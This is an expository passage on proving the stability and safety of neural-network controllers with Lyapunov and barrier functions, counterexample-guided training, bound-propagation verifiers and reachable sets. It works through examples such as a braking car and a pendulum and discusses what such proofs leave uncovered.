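A proof can put an upper limit on the worst-case loss because it covers every state in a region, which sampling, like any other search, can't do. But proving anything directly about a long rollout is hard, since the state after 200 steps depends on 200 nested copies of the controller. Lyapunov functions, which Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in the 1890s, replace the question about the whole run with one about a single step.

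A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number, much like an amount of energy. (In this section, $V$ no longer stands for the best achievable safety margin.) If we place the state where the system should come to rest at zero, $V$ has to satisfy three conditions:

- $V(0) = 0$
- $V(x) > 0$ for every other state
- $V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t)$ whenever $x_t \neq 0$

If $V$ and the closed loop are continuous, and the conditions hold throughout a closed and bounded region that the system can't leave, every run in that region settles to rest.

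The simplest example is $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t$ with $V = x^2$. Each step changes $V$ from $x^2$ to $0.81x^2$, a fall of 19%. Starting from $x_0 = 1$, $V$ falls from 1 to 0.81 to 0.656, and after 50 steps it is below 0.00003. We don't need to simulate this, because the inequality $0.81x^2 < x^2$ covers every nonzero starting point and runs of any length. Havens and colleagues' gradient search, by contrast, simulated a fixed number of steps, so it could miss a failure that happens later.

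The one-step condition also makes training easier. Its gradient contains one Jacobian of the closed loop instead of a product of a hundred, so it can't explode or vanish as the run gets longer.

The price is that we have to find a suitable $V$. A state where $V$ rises is a counterexample to $V$, and the controller itself may be perfectly safe. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a good example of this, a system that Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo constructed:

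$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1 x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2$$

The dots denote rates of change. Every run of this system settles to zero, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane.

### A region that the system can't leave

It isn't enough for $V$ to fall everywhere in a box, because a run can leave the box while $V$ falls. Suppose $V = x^2 + 100y^2$ falls at every step that starts in the square where $x$ and $y$ are between −1 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9), $V$ is 81.81. The next state could be (3, 0.5), where $V$ is only 34 but the run is outside the square, and we don't know whether $V$ will keep falling from there.

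We can fix this by making the claim only for states where $V < 1$. Every state outside the square has $V \ge 1$, so a run that starts where $V < 1$ can never leave the square. The states with $V < 1$ form an ellipse that reaches the left and right sides of the square but extends only 0.1 above and below its center. The ellipse covers 8% of the square, although we checked the condition on the whole square. A $V$ with rounder level sets would have covered much more.

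### Barrier functions

To satisfy a property such as "never touch the wall", the system doesn't have to settle. A barrier function $B$ is negative at every allowed initial state and zero or positive at every unsafe state. If no run can take $B$ from negative to zero, no run from an allowed initial state can become unsafe.

For the braking car, we can use the distance it needs to stop minus the distance it has:

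$$B = \frac{v^2}{10} - p$$

While the car brakes at 5 m/s², both distances shrink at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant. While it cruises, $B$ rises at $v$ metres per second. So $B$ can reach zero only if the car is still cruising when it needs all of its remaining distance to stop. At speeds up to 15 m/s, this never happens if $k$ is above 22.5 m.

This proves that $k = 23$ is safe from every initial state with $B < 0$, which is the whole feasible set. With $k = 18$, the condition fails for a car at 14 m/s that is 19.6 m from the wall, because it needs all of that distance to stop and hasn't started braking. Here we had a formula for $B$, but a barrier function usually has to be learned by a neural network and covers only part of the feasible set.

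### Training on violations

The same network training that reduces a safety loss can also look for a Lyapunov function. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller $\pi_\theta$ and a function $V_\phi$ together, with the violation loss

$$\max\big(0,\; V_\phi(f(x, \pi_\theta(x))) - V_\phi(x) + \delta\big)$$

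where $\delta$ is a margin. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by changing the controller, so that the next state has a lower $V$, or by changing $V$, so that it slopes downwards in the direction the system already moves.

If $\delta$ is zero and nothing forces $V$ to be positive, setting $V$ to zero everywhere minimizes the loss without proving anything. But a constant positive margin is impossible to satisfy near the rest state. In the example above, $V$ falls by $0.19x^2$, so a margin of 0.01 fails whenever $x$ is within about 0.23 of zero. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* therefore uses a margin proportional to $\|x\|^2$, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli mostly use networks that are positive by construction.

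A projected gradient search finds the states where the violation is worst. To see how this works, let $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, with the controller $u_t = -Kx_t$, $V = x^2$ and $x$ between −1 and 1. With $K = 2.1$ the controller overcorrects, so each step multiplies the state by −1.1. The violation is then

$$(1 - K)^2 x^2 - x^2 = 0.21x^2$$

A search from $x = 0.5$ climbs to $x = 1$, the edge of the region, where the violation is 0.21 and its gradient with respect to $K$ is 2.2. A gradient step with a step size of 0.1 lowers $K$ to 1.88, so each step of the system multiplies the state by −0.88. The condition then holds everywhere except at zero.

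With neural networks, Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random parameters often fails, because a random controller may make the system unstable. They train in stages:

1. Train the controller to imitate a standard linear controller.
2. Keep the controller fixed and train $V$ for it.
3. Train both for 500 epochs, searching for new violations every 10 epochs.
4. Submit both networks to a verifier. If the proof fails, add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data and return to 3.

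The search saves much verification time, because finding a violating state usually takes far less compute than proving that none exists. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes three ways to search: projected gradient ascent, particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients, and a generator network that turns random noise into states with a high violation loss. The paper doesn't compare how many violations each method finds. Two of its three examples use gradient ascent alone, the third combines it with a particle swarm, and none uses the generator.

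### How a verifier covers every state

A verifier has to show that the decrease $V(x_t) - V(x_{t+1})$ is positive at every state in a region. The simplest tool is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. For the system $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t$ and states between 0.5 and 1, $V(x_t)$ lies between 0.25 and 1, and $V(x_{t+1})$ lies between 0.2025 and 0.81. All we can conclude is that the decrease is at least

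$$0.25 - 0.81 = -0.56$$

The true minimum is +0.0475. The bound is so poor because it combines the smallest current $V$ with the largest next $V$, even though these come from different states.

Splitting the range fixes this. For states between $a$ and $b$, the bound is $a^2 - 0.81b^2$, which is positive if $b$ is less than about 1.11 times $a$. Seven such ranges are enough to cover 0.5 to 1. A verifier automates this with branch and bound, which splits any box where the bound is still inconclusive.

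*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that uses linear bounds instead of plain ranges. It breaks the dynamics, the controller and $V$ into elementary operations and encloses each one between two linear functions. Combining these gives a linear lower bound on the decrease in $V$ as a function of the state. A linear function over a box is lowest at a corner, so the minimum of this bound is easy to compute, and the box passes if that minimum is positive. The program can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, and reports each property as verified, falsified or unknown.

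Two other kinds of verifier are common. dReal uses interval arithmetic and works with smooth functions such as the sine. Mixed-integer programming represents each undecided ReLU unit exactly with a binary variable, but each one can double the number of combinations.

All of them have difficulty near the rest state, because the decrease goes to zero there. In the interval example, covering the states from 0.01 to 1 takes 44 ranges, and covering those from 0.000001 to 1 takes 132. No finite number of ranges covers every state down to zero, so verifiers leave out a small region around the rest state, and the proof shows only that the system gets close to it.

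*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* closes this hole with a separate argument. Near the rest state, the dynamics are almost linear, and a quadratic Lyapunov function is easy to find for the linear part. If the curvature of the dynamics is small enough, the same function also works for the full system. But the paper uses the largest curvature among densely sampled states as its upper bound, so this part of the proof still relies on sampling. A verifier could compute a guaranteed bound instead.

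### From a few states to a few more

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) introduced joint training of a neural controller and a Lyapunov function with counterexamples from a verifier. Early methods mostly dealt with continuous-time systems. As Ledesma Martin and Pauli recount, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) moved to discrete time and mixed-integer proofs, and Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) made training more efficient by adding gradient search. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used fast gradient search throughout training and linear bounds with branch and bound for the proof at the end. It also extended the approach to controllers that receive only partial measurements of the state.

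*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) allows for disturbances as well. Its condition lets $V$ rise, but only as far as the disturbance $w$ justifies:

$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \le \gamma^2\|w_t\|^2 - \|e_t\|^2$$

Here $e_t$ is the output that should stay small, and the designer chooses $\gamma$. A second condition keeps the system inside the certified region for any disturbance within its limits.

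Training stores the worst states and disturbances in a ranked buffer and draws from it alongside random samples. When the search has found no violations for a set number of epochs, the program simulates runs from a larger box, keeps the ones that settle, and enlarges the training region to contain them. Another loss term favors a $V$ that includes states just outside the initial region. After training, the program tries a series of sizes to find the largest region that the verifier can prove. At each size, it runs the search for violations before the verifier, to avoid a long proof attempt on a region with an obvious violation.

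The test system was a pendulum with two state variables and a controller with two more, so the proof covered four dimensions. In one experiment the disturbance was a torque of up to 10% of the motor's limit. In the other, the motor's effect could be wrong by up to 25%. The table gives the certified area in angle and angular velocity, and the total time for training and proof:

| Method | Area with disturbance | Minutes | Area with motor error | Minutes |
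|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| New verifier, no training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Train $V$ only | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Train $V$ and controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

With the disturbance, the certified area grew by a factor of 78. Using a better verifier on the original controller and $V$ accounted for a factor of 51, and training both networks contributed another factor of 1.5. So it makes sense to try a better verifier before retraining a controller that seems impossible to certify.

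These results also show the gap between search and proof. In the disturbance experiment, gradient search found no violations in a region with an area of 13.1, and the verifier could prove that there were none in 12.5 of it. The remaining 5% may contain violations that the search missed, or it may be safe but too hard to verify. The paper attributes the gap to loose bounds on the more complicated $V$, which is plausible because both areas were 8.2 before training.

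### The shape of V

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several forms of $V$ on a pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two state variables. They trained each form five times from different random seeds. After each successful proof, they tried to extend the verified box in rings, without retraining.

One form, a PLNet, is half the squared length of a network's output, and its construction keeps it between two bowls:

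$$\frac{\mu^2}{2}\|x\|^2 \le V(x) \le \frac{\nu^2}{2}\|x\|^2$$

These bounds guarantee that the certified region has a minimum size. Outside a square that extends a distance $d$ from its centre in each direction, $V$ is at least $\mu^2 d^2/2$. $V$ is below that value at every state closer to the centre than $d\mu/\nu$, so the certified region contains a circle of that radius. With the paper's settings of $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 2$, the radius is a quarter of $d$.

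The table shows the mean certified area after extension, the mean total time, and the number of failed submissions to the verifier. The number of failed submissions follows from the average number of rounds per run.

| Form of $V$ | Pendulum area | Failed proofs | Time (s) | Path area | Failed proofs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 821 | 0 of 5 | 259 | 24.2 | 2 of 7 | 156 |
| Quadratic | 324 | 0 of 5 | 159 | 55.8 | 0 of 5 | 73 |
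| Convex network | 256 | 22 of 27 | 239 | 13.0 | 12 of 17 | 107 |
| Plain network | 194 | 22 of 27 | 243 | 16.0 | 22 of 27 | 135 |

PLNet did best on the pendulum, but on the path task a simple quadratic function gave a region with more than twice the area of PLNet's in half the time. Most proofs failed for the more flexible networks, and their regions were smaller. A shape that fits the box seems to help more than flexibility. The smallest $\nu$ tested, which forces the roundest $V$, gave the largest region on both systems, though each value was run only once.

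We can't tell from the failed proofs how often a candidate that passed the search turned out to be wrong. Ledesma Martin and Pauli submit the networks after 500 epochs, whether or not the search is still finding violations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* waits until the search finds none, but doesn't report how many proofs failed or how long they took. The share of passing candidates that turn out to be wrong would directly measure how far we can trust a search that finds no violations.

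The pendulum areas in the two tables aren't comparable either. Both pendulums have a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, so gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 Nm. The first paper limits the motor to 0.75 Nm, which is barely enough to match this. Ledesma Martin and Pauli allow 6 Nm, which makes it far easier to hold the pendulum up from any angle.

### Exact certification, one piece at a time

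A network of ReLU units divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and is linear, apart from a constant, on each. Yarbrough and colleagues use this to check $V$ exactly. Their program lists all the pieces by crossing from each one to its neighbours, and many processors can do this in parallel. On a single piece, the lowest value of $V$ is at a corner, so checking the corners proves that $V$ is positive. The slope of $V$ is constant there too, so the condition that $V$ falls becomes

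$$\nabla V \cdot f(x) < 0$$

with $f$ now giving the rate of change of the state. Only $f$ varies within the piece, so the verifier's bounds are much tighter than if it had to bound $V$ as well. This also allows a smaller hole around the rest state, with a radius of $10^{-6}$ compared with about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ for two rival tools.

They also prove that checking either condition is co-NP-complete. A violating state is easy to check once found, but no known method can always rule out violations in a reasonable time. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, although it often stays manageable. For one network with eight inputs, the program listed 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes.

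The program doesn't train controllers. It takes a finished one and learns only $V$, returning to training whenever it finds a violation. These are some of its average times, with a limit of one hour per run:

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Hyperlyve (s) | Fastest rival (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | yes | 11 | 318 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | no | 43 | 251 |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | yes | 3,194 | none succeeded |
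| Epidemic in a network | 10 | no | 77 | none succeeded |

The ten-dimensional result is impressive, but that system has no controller. The largest system with a neural controller had four state variables and took 53 minutes. Its $V$ had 3,010 pieces, less than a third as many as the Lorenz system's, so most of the extra time probably went into bounding the dynamics and the controller, which listing the pieces faster won't speed up much.

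The comparison is also not fully direct, because Yarbrough and colleagues certify a whole box, while two of their three rivals certify a region that runs can't leave. In one test, the box extends from −10 to 10 in both coordinates of the system by Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo. From (10, 10), $x_1$ grows at a rate of 90 and reaches about 8,100 before it comes back. We know it comes back only because we can solve the equations. Showing that $V$ decreases along runs inside the box proves nothing about a run after it leaves, so without further work the proof covers only the part of the box where $V$ is below its lowest value on the edge.

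### Training on reachable sets

Besides using a Lyapunov function, we can avoid reasoning about long runs by following all the runs at once. The reachable set at time $t$ contains every state the system could be in after $t$ steps from any allowed initial state, under any allowed disturbance. We can rarely compute it exactly, but a verifier can enclose it in a box. Li and colleagues show how to compute such a box for one step, then use it as the input for the next.

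If we compute the highest safety loss that any sequence of states in these boxes could have, we get an upper bound $\bar{W}$ on the worst-case loss. Together with the highest loss from a search, it encloses the true value:

$$\hat{W}(\theta) \le W(\theta) \le \bar{W}(\theta)$$

For the braking car with $k = 23$, suppose initial distances range from 23 to 40 m and speeds from 5 to 15 m/s. The car always starts braking with 23 m left and needs between 2.5 and 22.5 m to stop, so its margin is at least 0.5 m from every initial state. Our search from (30, 10) also ended at a margin of 0.5 m, so the two bounds are equal and the worst-case loss is exactly −0.5 m.

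A verifier computes its bounds with additions, multiplications and minima, so the bounds have gradients and a training program can minimise $\bar{W}$ directly. If $\bar{W}$ falls below zero, the controller is safe from every allowed initial state, and no separate proof is needed. Unlike training on initial states found by search, this method can't overlook a failure, but it can go wrong in another way.

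With the controller $u_t = -0.1x_t$, the earlier system $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step. If the initial state is between −1 and 1, the next state is between −0.9 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range, −1.1 to 1.1, because it adds the action's range, −0.1 to 0.1, to the state's range and ignores the fact that the action always opposes the state.

| Steps | True range | Interval bound |
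|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.9 | ±1.1 |
| 10 | ±0.35 | ±2.6 |
| 50 | ±0.005 | ±117 |

Training on this bound would make the controller worse. With a gain of $K$, the bound grows by a factor of $1 + K$ per step, so gradient descent would lower $K$ to zero and switch the controller off.

Linear bounds avoid the problem here because they express the action in terms of the state, so $x_t$ and $-0.1x_t$ combine to give exactly $0.9x_t$. With a neural controller, the bounds are only approximate. For a ReLU unit whose input $z$ is between −1 and 1, the best straight upper bound is $(z + 1)/2$, which is 0.5 too high at $z = 0$. The linear bound is exact if the input is always positive or always negative, and smaller boxes help because this is true of more units.

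Enclosing the result in a new axis-aligned box at every step adds further error. For example, if a system rotates the state by 45° per step, each new box must be 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original.

The effect of such errors depends on how strongly the controller pulls runs together. If the true set shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and the approximations add 5% of the current width, the bound still shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per step. If they add 15%, the bound grows by a factor of 1.05 per step and is 131 times its starting width after 100 steps. Slightly tighter approximations or a slightly more stable controller can therefore turn a useless bound into a good one.

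This is probably why Ma, Wu and colleagues, in their 2025 work on a taxiing plane and two cars, extended the verifier's bounds over the run in stages. Early in training, bounds over the full run would have been too loose to give a useful gradient. Starting the bounds from single sampled states also kept the boxes small, but it proved nothing about the states in between.

Splitting $X_0$ into small boxes would also cover those states, but the number of boxes grows with dimension as fast as the number of grid points. Another option is to apply certified bounds to the one-step Lyapunov condition, so errors can't build up over the run. Ledesma Martin and Pauli list *Certified training with branch-and-bound for Lyapunov-stable neural control* (2026) among the recent methods that use bound propagation for both training and the final check.

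Even a fairly tight upper bound can make the controller too cautious. If $\bar{W}$ is always 2 m above the true worst-case loss, the controller has to leave 2 m of unnecessary space before the car counts as safe. Running a search on the final controller gives $\hat{W}$, and the unnecessary space is at most $\bar{W} - \hat{W}$.

### What a proof doesn't cover

Every proof here is about a model, so it may not hold for the real system. For $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t$, the function $V = x^2$ would still work if the true factor were 0.95, but not if it were 1.02. If a disturbance can also move the state by up to 0.05 at each step, $V$ is certain to fall only while $x$ is more than 0.5 from zero. The system then settles into a band around its rest state instead of reaching it.

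A proof can allow for errors like these if the designer can bound their size, as the pendulum proof does with a 25% motor error. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* starts from measurements of an unknown system and, in one example, proves that the controller works for every model consistent with the data and a known bound on the noise. But it assumes that the designer knows which mathematical terms can appear in the dynamics. A missing term, such as friction that depends on temperature, would invalidate the proof without warning.

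The length of the model's time steps can matter too. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use steps of 0.05 seconds and extend some of their pendulum proofs to angular velocities near 30 radians per second. At that speed the pendulum turns 1.5 radians, almost a quarter of a circle, in one step. The model computes gravity's pull only once per step, so its next state could be quite far from a real pendulum's.

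A proof also applies only to states inside its region. The barrier function showed that the car with $k = 23$ is safe at up to 15 m/s. At 16 m/s it needs 25.6 m to stop, so it hits the wall. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* certifies a controller for the Lorenz system, a well-known example of chaos, within a cube that extends 1 unit from the rest state in each direction. Without control, the system wanders about 20 units away in the same coordinates. The controller may well work that far out, but the proof doesn't cover those states.

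Finally, the property itself may be too weak. In the pendulum experiment with a disturbance, $\gamma$ was 100 and the disturbance could reach 0.075 Nm. Over a long run, the condition therefore limits the root-mean-square size of the pendulum's state only to

$$100 \times 0.075 = 7.5$$

in radians and radians per second. A circle with the certified area of 12.5 would have a radius of 2, so the guarantee that the pendulum stays inside the region is probably much more informative than the performance bound.

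Stability can be the wrong property to prove, since a drone can satisfy it even if its path to a perfect hover passes through a tree. Even a barrier function guarantees safety only for the quantities its variables describe. If $p$ is the distance from the wall to a sensor 1 m behind the car's front bumper, a correct proof that $p$ stays at or above 0.5 m still allows the bumper to hit the wall.
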